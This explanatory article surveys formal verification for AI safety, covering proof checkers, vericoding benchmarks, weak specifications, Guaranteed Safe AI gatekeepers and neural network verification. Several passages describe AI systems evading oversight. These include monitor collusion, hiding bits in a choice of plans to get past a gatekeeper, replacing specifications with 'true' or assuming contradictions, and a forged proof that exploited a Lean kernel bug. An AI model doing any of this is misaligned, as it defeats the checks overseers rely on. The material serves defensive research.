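Language models can read code on which a proof search would fail. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

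Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After every ten-round game, each agent saw the other's code and could rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten games per run.

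The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game, and much less after that. The agents still adapted to each other: from the second game on, a judge model classified only 9.9% of the new programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents mostly settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. This was reasonable because the game had ten rounds, so a player could punish defection without reading any code. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the problem FairBot solves, in which the players meet only once. In a different game, one agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move. The study didn't use formal verification.

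Glass replaced the code with short documents in ordinary English, one for each strategy. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what each strategy would do. One player could either split a sum equally or keep it all, and the other had no say. Nine strategies played every possible pairing in both roles.

The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, was to share with the other player if and only if the other player would share with Mirror. This is FairBot's rule without the proof. Mirror shared with every strategy except the one that always kept everything. When Mirror played itself, the rule allowed either both players sharing or both taking, and the model chose sharing. Löb's theorem settles this question for two FairBots, but here the answer depended on the model's judgement. Glass points out that a model used as a judge can recognise the same strategy in different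 words, but can also misread a cooperative strategy.

Cooperation by proof has not worked well as a model of how agents think. The language models in these experiments predicted, imitated and responded to past behaviour, but none chose an action by finding a proof. Even programs designed to choose this way can rarely carry out the proof search. Payor's lemma may lead to a more realistic model, but researchers would first need to find a strategy based on it that doesn't cooperate with DefectBot.

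The mathematics has held up much better. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the FairBot argument to show how programs that read each other can sustain cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues' Lean development is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it in about two months. The players in these games reason by proof, which the researchers studying them use as an outside check.

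Duclaux and colleagues were interested in harmful cooperation, such as collusion between AI systems that are supposed to monitor each other. They varied how much eight simple programs could learn about their opponents and simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Cooperation generally increased as the programs learned more about each other. This suggests that people who use one AI to oversee another may want to limit what the two can learn about each other, although eight small programs are weak evidence about how language models would behave.

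## Checking programs that AI writes

A proof checker can't collude with the AI it oversees, because it applies the same fixed rules to a text no matter who wrote it. It can therefore be used even when the AI is completely untrustworthy.

### From LCF to Lean

In 1972 Robin Milner built a proof checker called LCF at Stanford. It stored every proof in full and kept running out of memory. At Edinburgh, Milner and colleagues designed a successor around a new programming language, ML, which treated theorems as a special type of data. Only the logic's rules of inference could create a theorem, so the computer could discard a proof after carrying out its steps. Users could write any program they liked to search for proofs. A faulty program might fail to produce a theorem, but it couldn't produce a false one as long as the kernel, the few functions that implemented the rules, was correct.

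In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the same division of labour to programs from strangers. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the owner of a computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read. The programmer sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The computer works out from the code what the proof has to establish, checks the proof, and only then runs the program. If someone changes the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the changed program still follows the policy. The Linux checker Keel works the same way. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from programs to an AI's answers, so that a tax calculation, for example, would arrive with a proof that it follows the published rules. The paper leaves aside whether the rules are correct.

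Lean keeps LCF's division between a small kernel and untrusted tools for finding proofs. In Dafny, a language Rustan Leino introduced in 2010, and Verus, which adds proofs to the widely used language Rust, the programmer states what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. The tool turns this into logical statements, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. This takes much less effort than a Lean proof, but users have to trust the solver and the tool that generates the statements, both of which are far larger than Lean's kernel.

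In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes that people write only the specification and leave both the code and the proof to an AI. The person then needs only a proof checker, which Tegmark says can be as short as 300 lines of Python. Tegmark would like to avoid deploying the most powerful neural networks, and use them only to discover algorithms and write these as verified programs. This plan relies on a conjecture that more intelligent networks can express a larger share of what they know as code. It would also require a specification for each job, and nobody knows how to write one for many of the things people use AI for, such as giving advice.

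### A sorting function that returns nothing

Even a simple job can have a bad specification, as in the earlier example, where a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the specification. For lists of whole numbers, an engineer might write that specification in Dafny as follows, and an AI might fill in the part between the braces.

```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
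  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The "ensures" line requires the output ys to be in order, so no number can be larger than one that comes after it. An empty list has no positions, so the condition holds and Dafny accepts the program.

The engineer might add that the output must be as long as the input. A program that returns a list of zeros of the right length would then pass. The engineer could also require the input and output to contain the same numbers. But a program could still turn [2, 1, 1] into [1, 2, 2], which is in order, has the right length and contains only 1s and 2s. The specification has to count how often each number occurs, which takes one more line:

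```
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repetition does. With this line, every input has exactly one acceptable output. The smallest number in xs must be in ys, and it must come first because ys is in order. If we remove it from both lists, the same argument determines the second number, then the third, until both lists are empty.

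The corrected specification still sets no limit on how long the program may take. A program that tries every ordering of the list until it finds a sorted one would pass, although a list of 20 different numbers has more than two billion billion orderings. *P³* (2026) found that when a specification sets no limit on running time, AI agents sometimes meet it with impractical programs of this kind.

### What users still have to trust

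A machine-checked proof about a program leaves five things to trust:

- The kernel has to reject every invalid proof. Users of Dafny and Verus rely on the solver instead.
- The axioms have to be true. Lean has three standard ones, and an author who could add another might prove anything, so careful users have Lean list the axioms behind each proof.
- The compiler has to turn the program into machine instructions without changing what it does. If the proof is about a translation of the program into another language, the translation has to be right too.
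- The hardware has to carry out those instructions correctly.
- The specification has to express what its author wanted.

The kernel was tested unusually hard in 2026, because AI models had become good at finding flaws in software. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, although it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's chief architect, de Moura, the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. Someone could put an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

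The disproof also passed an out-of-date version of nanoda, an independent Lean checker. Nanoda did inspect the hidden expression, but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Kumar thought this was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen a public report of the nanoda bug. A second checker makes a forged proof much harder to write, but evidently not impossible.

Some people proposed restricting the programming features that the disproof had used to reach the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could bypass those features and write directly to the files that the kernel reads.

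AI also helped with the repairs. A researcher at OpenAI used a model specialised in security to find several more mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda would have caught. In October, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Lean would come with four additional kernels. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent.

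That proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but not in the compiler and supporting software it runs on. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) showed that such a mistake led Lean to accept a few lines of nonsense as a proof of the theorem. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel's logic. Lean's developers also provide a version of con-leche in Rust because the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs as Lean's.

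### Why Löb's theorem doesn't interfere

Neither the AI nor the checker faces the Löbian obstacle. The AI only has to produce a proof, not believe it or have any view about proofs it might write later. A program that guessed at random until a proof passed would be equally acceptable. The checker examines one finished proof at a time, so it needs no reflection principle, and people outside the system can vouch for its theory.

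Con-leche comes closer to the obstacle than most verified programs because it is itself a proof checker. Its consistency is a claim about every proof it will ever accept, much like the claim that the parent agent couldn't prove about its successor. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, but the proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. People can supply that assumption from outside, but an agent that can reason only in its own theory can't. The same question arises when the program being checked is a new version of the AI, even if the checker stays outside the AI.

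### How much AI can prove

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often AI models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They called this vericoding, as opposed to "vibe coding", in which a model writes possibly faulty code from a plain-English description. Their benchmark had 12,504 specifications in three languages. Nine models tried the tasks, usually with five attempts each, and saw the checker's error messages between attempts.

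| Language | Specifications | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The success rates leave out specifications that failed quality checks, as well as about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications. The last column, which people often quote, combines the results of nine models, and no single model did nearly as well. Bursuc and colleagues thought success rates were lowest in Lean mainly because models had learned it from mathematics rather than from programs. Adding plain-English descriptions to the specifications made no significant difference.

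Later results come from other benchmarks, though one result covers some of the same tasks. The 2025 benchmark included 189 Lean tasks from a collection called VERINA, and the nine models together solved 25% of them. In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues settled all 189 by proving each statement or its negation, in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. Their system used Anthropic's Fable 5, which could hand parts of a proof to copies of itself and used more than 300 copies in the hardest cases. Comparing the two results exaggerates the progress, because the 2025 models also had to write the programs and had far fewer tries.

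Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove that the Rust programs supplied with 1,007 programming contest problems met their specifications. When VeriContest appeared in May 2026, the best model proved about 14% on its first attempt, using Verus. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model could submit a proof up to 40 times, but 71% passed the first time. The switch to Lean doesn't explain much of the improvement, since Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the original Verus rules.

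Much of the work in such a proof is finding a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time the program goes round a loop. One of the contest problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program tracks the digits left to process and those already reversed, so for 123 it goes through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that continuing the reversal from the current pair gives the right answer. This is true at the start and each step preserves it, so when no digits are left, the second number is the right answer. Opus 5.5 found this invariant without seeing the benchmark's own proof, and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in around two minutes.

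These systems still fail many harder tests. Ganguly and colleagues had AI agents write 11,533 new specifications for translated Rust programs, then gave their prover 30 minutes for each of 2,000 of them. It proved 52.7% of those 2,000. The rate was 84% for statements about special cases, such as empty inputs, but 31% for full descriptions of what a program should do. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since an AI wrote them and nobody had proved them beforehand.

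Most of these programs are short puzzles, but some projects are larger. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports 37 verified algorithms, mainly from geometry and the theory of networks, with more than 74,000 lines of Dafny. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built and verified their own version of zlib, a widely used compression library.

Proofs of mathematical theorems have become plentiful too. *FORMATHEORIA* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people took eleven years to write about 500,000 lines of formal proof for the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. With AI assistance, Nie, Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 994,000 lines about finite groups in roughly seven months. On the same day in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s which implies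 that a quantity called the permanent is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Both proofs came with Lean versions, as had become customary (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A few days earlier, an AI-written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis had arrived with 17.4 million lines of Lean (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). No person could read that much, so confidence in the result depends on the kernel and on a correct statement of the theorem.

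### Getting the specification right

Weak specifications occur in serious software as well as in textbook examples. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes one in IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several computers in agreement. IronFleet ran each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Other researchers removed the code that discards duplicate requests, and the damaged program still passed verification.

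Silva and colleagues built a tool that tests whether a specification allows more than one output for the same input. It writes a short program that calls a method twice on the same input, and has Dafny try to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's specification, not its code, so the proof succeeds only if the specification allows a single output. If the proof fails, the tool makes small changes to the method's code to look for a version that still meets the specification but gives a different output for some input.

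One method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. If the only rung is 463 units up and the highest allowed step is 1 unit, the answer is 462. But the specification, which its benchmark had labelled strong, required only that the answer not be negative, so a version that always returned 0 also passed.

Of 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak in this sense. The benchmarks included many specifications already labelled weak, so specifications for software in use may be weak less often. The labelling errors are more worrying. In one benchmark, among files with a single method, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak.

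A specification can be weak on purpose. If a program sorts people by age, the engineer may not care which of two 40-year-olds comes first. A strong specification can still be wrong, such as one that allows exactly one output for each list but demands descending order when the engineer wanted ascending. The tool can find where a specification allows more outputs than its author intended, but the author has to judge whether that matters.

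An AI can also turn a good specification into a bad one. Bursuc and colleagues watched for models that replaced the required condition with "true", which any program satisfies, or inserted a command telling the checker to assume a contradiction. The usual remedy is to lock the theorem statement before the AI starts. Serbanuta and colleagues let the AI fill in only the proof, and accepted it only if everything around it was byte-for-byte identical to the original. Ganguly and colleagues also had one agent write the statements and another prove them, so the prover couldn't choose easier ones. These measures work well against tampering, but a locked statement can still be wrong. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated badly from another language.

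Testing can catch some of these errors. A good specification for sorting should accept [1, 2, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2], and reject both the empty list and [1, 1, 3]. The engineer's first specification accepts all three. The contest benchmark includes tests of this kind, and Serbanuta and colleagues used them to confirm 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications. For most of the remaining 349, the tests couldn't finish or didn't apply. An AI agent reviewed 171 of the 349 individually, and a sample of 40 from the other 178. It found no errors, but 138 specifications were never checked individually.

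Attempting a proof can also reveal that a specification requires too much, because the proof fails and the AI may even prove that the program violates the specification. It doesn't reveal that a specification requires too little, since that only makes the proof easier. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives an example of a statement that requires too much. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A careless Lean version refers to natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false and has no valid proof, though Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

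The remaining safeguard is for people to read the specification, which can be quick for a two-line theorem. Doing so would have caught a problem with OpenAI's October 2026 release of hundreds of mathematics papers. According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code don't state the paper's main theorem in Lean. OpenAI never said that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume it.

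A formal statement gets much harder to read as it relies on more definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills hundreds of papers and books. To understand the Lean statement, a reader has to go through about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the most intricate ones. Specifications for large programs are likely to be hard to read too, since they may have to describe file formats, network protocols and the behaviour of other software.

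AI can help write and review these statements, but its translations need checking too. In a pilot study of ten passages from mathematical texts, Nie and colleagues found that six of the AI's Lean translations were correct without review. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that no algorithm can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than any computational problem. They also found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Such a mismatch casts doubt only on the written argument, because the Lean theorem is still proved. Their general result is less serious for software than for old texts, because an engineer who notices an ambiguity can decide what the program should do.

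## Checking plans, actions and trained networks

A specification for a sorting program only has to mention lists, but one for an AI that helps to run a power grid has to mention overheated cables and blackouts. No proof can connect the AI's commands to those outcomes without a description of how the grid works. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a family of designs that include such a description. Each design has a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its environment. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

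Dalrymple and colleagues argued that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance, because testers may miss the inputs that matter. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compared this to bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

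In the strictest versions of the design, the AI can't act directly. It proposes actions to a gatekeeper, which allows only those the verifier approves. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. Like the proof checkers in the previous section, the gatekeeper only checks finished proofs, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle.

### One action through the gatekeeper

The following example uses invented numbers. An AI proposes switching off a small power line for an hour so that a crew can repair it, which would push the line's power onto a larger one. The specification is that the larger line must have at most a 10 in 100,000 chance of carrying more than 500 megawatts during that hour. The world model contains these statements:

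- The larger line now carries 300 megawatts.
- Switching off the small line adds between 80 and 100 megawatts.
- Rising demand adds between 0 and 60 megawatts.
- These ranges hold unless a power station fails, which has a probability of at most 3 in 100,000, or the weather forecast is badly wrong, which has a probability of at most 4 in 100,000.

Each of the two ranges is an uncertainty set. The model assigns no probabilities to the values in it, and the verifier has to account for all of them. The proof has four steps.

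1. If no station fails and the forecast is right, the larger line carries at most 300 + 100 + 60 = 460 megawatts, which is below the limit.
2. An overload therefore requires a station failure or a bad forecast.
3. The probability of at least one of these is at most 3 + 4 = 7 in 100,000, whether or not they are independent.
4. Since 7 is less than 10, the action meets the specification, and the gatekeeper lets it through.

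Suppose the AI instead proposes a larger change that could add as much as 150 megawatts. The worst case is now 300 + 150 + 60 = 510 megawatts, so the proof fails. The gatekeeper blocks the action, even if demand rarely rises by the full 60 megawatts. Uncertainty sets make the guarantee more trustworthy, but they also rule out some actions that would have been safe.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, considers how an AI could hide a message in its choice among acceptable plans in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. If 1,024 repair schedules all meet the specification, the choice of schedule can carry ten bits of information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that no other plan meets the specification. The AI could then only submit the plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable plan, so Ammann also allows a looser rule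 that limits how much information the choice can carry.

### When the world model is wrong

The line could still overheat even if every step of the proof is valid, because a sensor gave a false reading or the engineers forgot about another line. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this risk. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is 99.8% for a day but 42% for a year.

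Model error can easily add far more risk than the verifier calculated. If the grid model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong during the hour of the repair, the limit on the probability of an overload rises from 7 to 107 in 100,000. The value of ε has to come from experience with the model, because a proof can't supply it.

This is the central point of the main written critique of the approach, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson discusses the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the software would not fail because of certain bugs in its code, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even perfect software would leave the other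 80%. Dickson also points out that engineers who model bridges get estimates, not guarantees.

Dickson took the proposal to promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can contain probabilities, and Ammann added that a proof that some harm has at most a 1% chance of happening is neither a certainty nor a mere estimate. Both are right about what the paper proposed, but their point doesn't answer the main objection, because a limit of 7 in 100,000 depends on the world model just as much as a limit of zero would.

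A better reply is that a model can be imprecise and still be true. The grid model predicts a range for the flow on the line, not an exact value. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows everything that can really happen and some things that can't. Such a model doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions, a requirement Dickson had considered a further obstacle.

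Their dispute about synthetic DNA shows how much this helps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested verifying that a DNA sequence has a low risk of harmful uses. Dickson argued that this would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replied that a virus can't infect anyone unless one of its proteins helps it enter a human cell. A verifier would only need to model each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. It would also reject some useful gene therapies.

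Ammann's version needs a far smaller model but guarantees less. Dickson had mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells, which a test for cell entry wouldn't catch. Even the smaller model may not be feasible yet. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, said that proving DNA safe would take quantum chemistry far beyond what scientists can do now.

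More broadly, Hatfield-Dodds complained that a world model only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making assumptions explicit helps because outsiders can read and challenge them, but it doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

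### Monitoring and narrow domains

Engineers can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. In the grid example, the model implies that the larger line will carry at most 460 megawatts if nothing unusual happens. If a monitor reads 470, the model or one of its assumptions is wrong, but the line is still 30 megawatts below its limit. The monitor can then switch control to a simpler, more cautious backup system.

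Ammann describes a design that relies on this backup even more heavily. The verifier looks at least two steps ahead and checks only that the backup could still bring the grid back to safety, not that the AI will keep it safe indefinitely. If the AI's next moves would leave the grid in a state the backup couldn't recover from, the backup takes over first. This makes the proofs much easier, provided a cautious system can recover from most situations.

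A commenter on Ammann's reply called the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible", and argued that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. The second point is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But monitoring helps only if it gives warning in time to act, so it would be little use against a synthesised virus that had already infected someone.

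Ammann recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. The approach also assumes that the AI can't discover and exploit new physical principles, since no existing world model would cover what the AI might do with them.

People are the hardest part of most environments to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. This can work for a power grid, where the choices of millions of customers largely average out. Another commenter on the reply asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. With a chatbot, no answer is provably safe if the model allows readers to do anything after reading it, and someone has to justify ruling out any reaction. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising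 for chatbots, which are one of the most common uses of AI.

Dickson's last objection was that a buyer can't tell whether a proof applies to the machine in front of them, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Ammann proposed using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but this requires tamper-proof hardware.

### The British programme

The largest attempt to build such gatekeepers was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The first of its three tracks would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, the second would train AI systems to use those tools, and the third would apply the results in areas such as energy. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus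 that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Applications for the track's second phase were about to close, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

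In May 2026 Ammann, who had become the programme's director, published a new plan. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will now focus on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme still plans to cover power grids, transport and medical devices later, but it is due to end in 2027.

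Some evidence supports the choice of cybersecurity. HACMS, an earlier programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, built verified software components for real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The components, which included a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The main drawback was that proofs took much more work as systems grew, but AI can now do a lot of that work. Dalrymple's preferred first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power stations and water systems.

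A firewall also needs a much simpler world model than a grid does, since the model mostly has to describe what messages an attacker could send. The programme has therefore moved towards problems where Dickson's objection is weakest. The objection still partly applies, because attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

ARIA made the change because AI was progressing quickly and an international agreement looked unlikely. Neither reason implies that gatekeepers don't work. But the programme has not yet shown that a gatekeeper can safely control a complicated physical system, and its new plan makes this less of a priority.

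### Certificates that cover every future step

The proof about the power line covered a single hour. A controller that runs for years needs a different kind of proof. Neural certificates can provide one, and Ammann's plan gives them an important role.

A simple certificate doesn't need a neural network. Suppose a grid should run at 50 hertz, and let x be its frequency minus 50. Every second the controller removes a tenth of x, but disturbances can shift the frequency by up to 0.02 hertz in either direction. The grid starts within 0.2 hertz of 50 and becomes unsafe when it is more than 0.5 hertz away.

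If the difference is at most 0.2 now, then a second later it is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2. The same calculation applies to every later second, so the difference never exceeds 0.2. The certificate is the range from −0.2 to 0.2. It contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and the grid can't leave it. Checking these three facts takes one line of arithmetic and proves that the grid will never reach an unsafe state.

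A real controller may have many variables that affect each other in complicated ways, and nobody can guess a suitable range. Researchers can instead train a neural network to draw the boundary. Nobody has to trust the training, because a verifier checks that the boundary has the right properties. But the verifier then has to prove those properties of a neural network for every possible state of the system.

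### Bounds on a network's output

The basic method for such proofs is to follow a range of inputs through the network. Take a tiny network that decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. Its only input is the picture's brightness x, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and it has two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

The output is y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.1, and the network reports a stop sign if y is positive. The claim to prove is that it reports a stop sign at every brightness.

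1. Since x lies between 0 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
2. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The smallest possible y is therefore 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4, and the largest is 1 − 0 + 0.1 = 1.1.

These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the claim. The lower bound combines h₁ = 0, which happens only when x is 0, with h₂ = 0.5, which happens only when x is 1. Splitting the range of x in half fixes this. When x is at most 0.5, h₂ is 0, so y is at least 0.1. When x is at least 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so y is again at least 0.1.

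A verifier can also track how each neuron depends on the input. For x between 0 and 1, h₁ equals x and h₂ is never more than half of x. So y is at least x − 0.5x + 0.1, which is never below 0.1. This proof needs no splitting. The strongest verifiers combine both techniques. Splitting alone soon becomes impractical, because each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases.

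In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report what these methods can now verify. The table shows some of the competition's tests.

| Test | Parameters in the largest network | What the verifier has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for control systems | 4,000 | Whether the system stays safe from every state in the allowed range |
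| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | Whether the advice is suitable for whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 76,000 | Whether tiny changes to the pixels can change the label |
| Power flow | 680,000 | Whether predicted settings stay close to the grid's physical limits when demand varies |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether changing one or more pixels can change the label |

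The winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to 1,182 others. A program called Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

These results look better than they would for networks in general. Participants chose the main track's problems by vote. The researchers who supplied the vision transformers had made them unusually small, with two or three layers, to keep the proofs manageable, and the transformers classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The control certificates covered systems with no more than six variables.

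Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier, trained to be provably robust, that labelled 84% of its test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 parts in 255. A similar network trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 parts in 255 labelled 57% correctly, and its provable share was 35%.

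The verifiers can be wrong. The program in fourth place gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. When a verifier reports that a claim is true, it doesn't have to supply a proof that a small kernel could check. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a longer-term goal. Until then, users have to trust a large, complicated program, which proof assistants had already made unnecessary in the 1970s.

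Hatfield-Dodds argues that large models are completely out of reach, because even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far bigger than anything these tools can usefully verify. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that many proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. The competition had this problem too. Rounding can decide whether a counterexample near the boundary is valid, so the organisers had to specify the exact software version that would judge it. A proof with a wide enough margin would still hold after rounding, but someone would have to work out how wide.

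### Proofs built from an explanation

The competition's verifiers mostly treat a network as a long list of calculations. A proof might be much shorter if it used an explanation of what the network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by studying a network's internal calculations. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried turning such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

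Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right about 99.9% of the time. The researchers found that a network gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one just below it, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The network then copies whatever it attends to.

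The network has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ calculations. Two facts about the network allow a shorter proof. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and the output depends on a weighted average of what each number contributes. So if the network handles 10, 10, 63, 5 and 20, 20, 63, 5 correctly, along with a few similar inputs, it must also handle 10, 20, 63, 5 correctly. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

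| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the whole explanation | 70% | 2²¹ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer calculations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but guarantees much less. Its explanation of the network leaves out small parts that seemed unimportant, so the proof has to assume that those parts reduce performance as much as possible.

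This assumption gets worse as errors pass from one calculation to the next. If ten parts of a network each cause an error of up to 1 unit, the worst possible total is 10, although independent random errors would usually add up to about 3. A proof can use the smaller figure only if there is a reason the errors don't all point the same way. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short reason. In one attempt, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suggest that heuristic estimates might work better than worst-case proofs in such cases.

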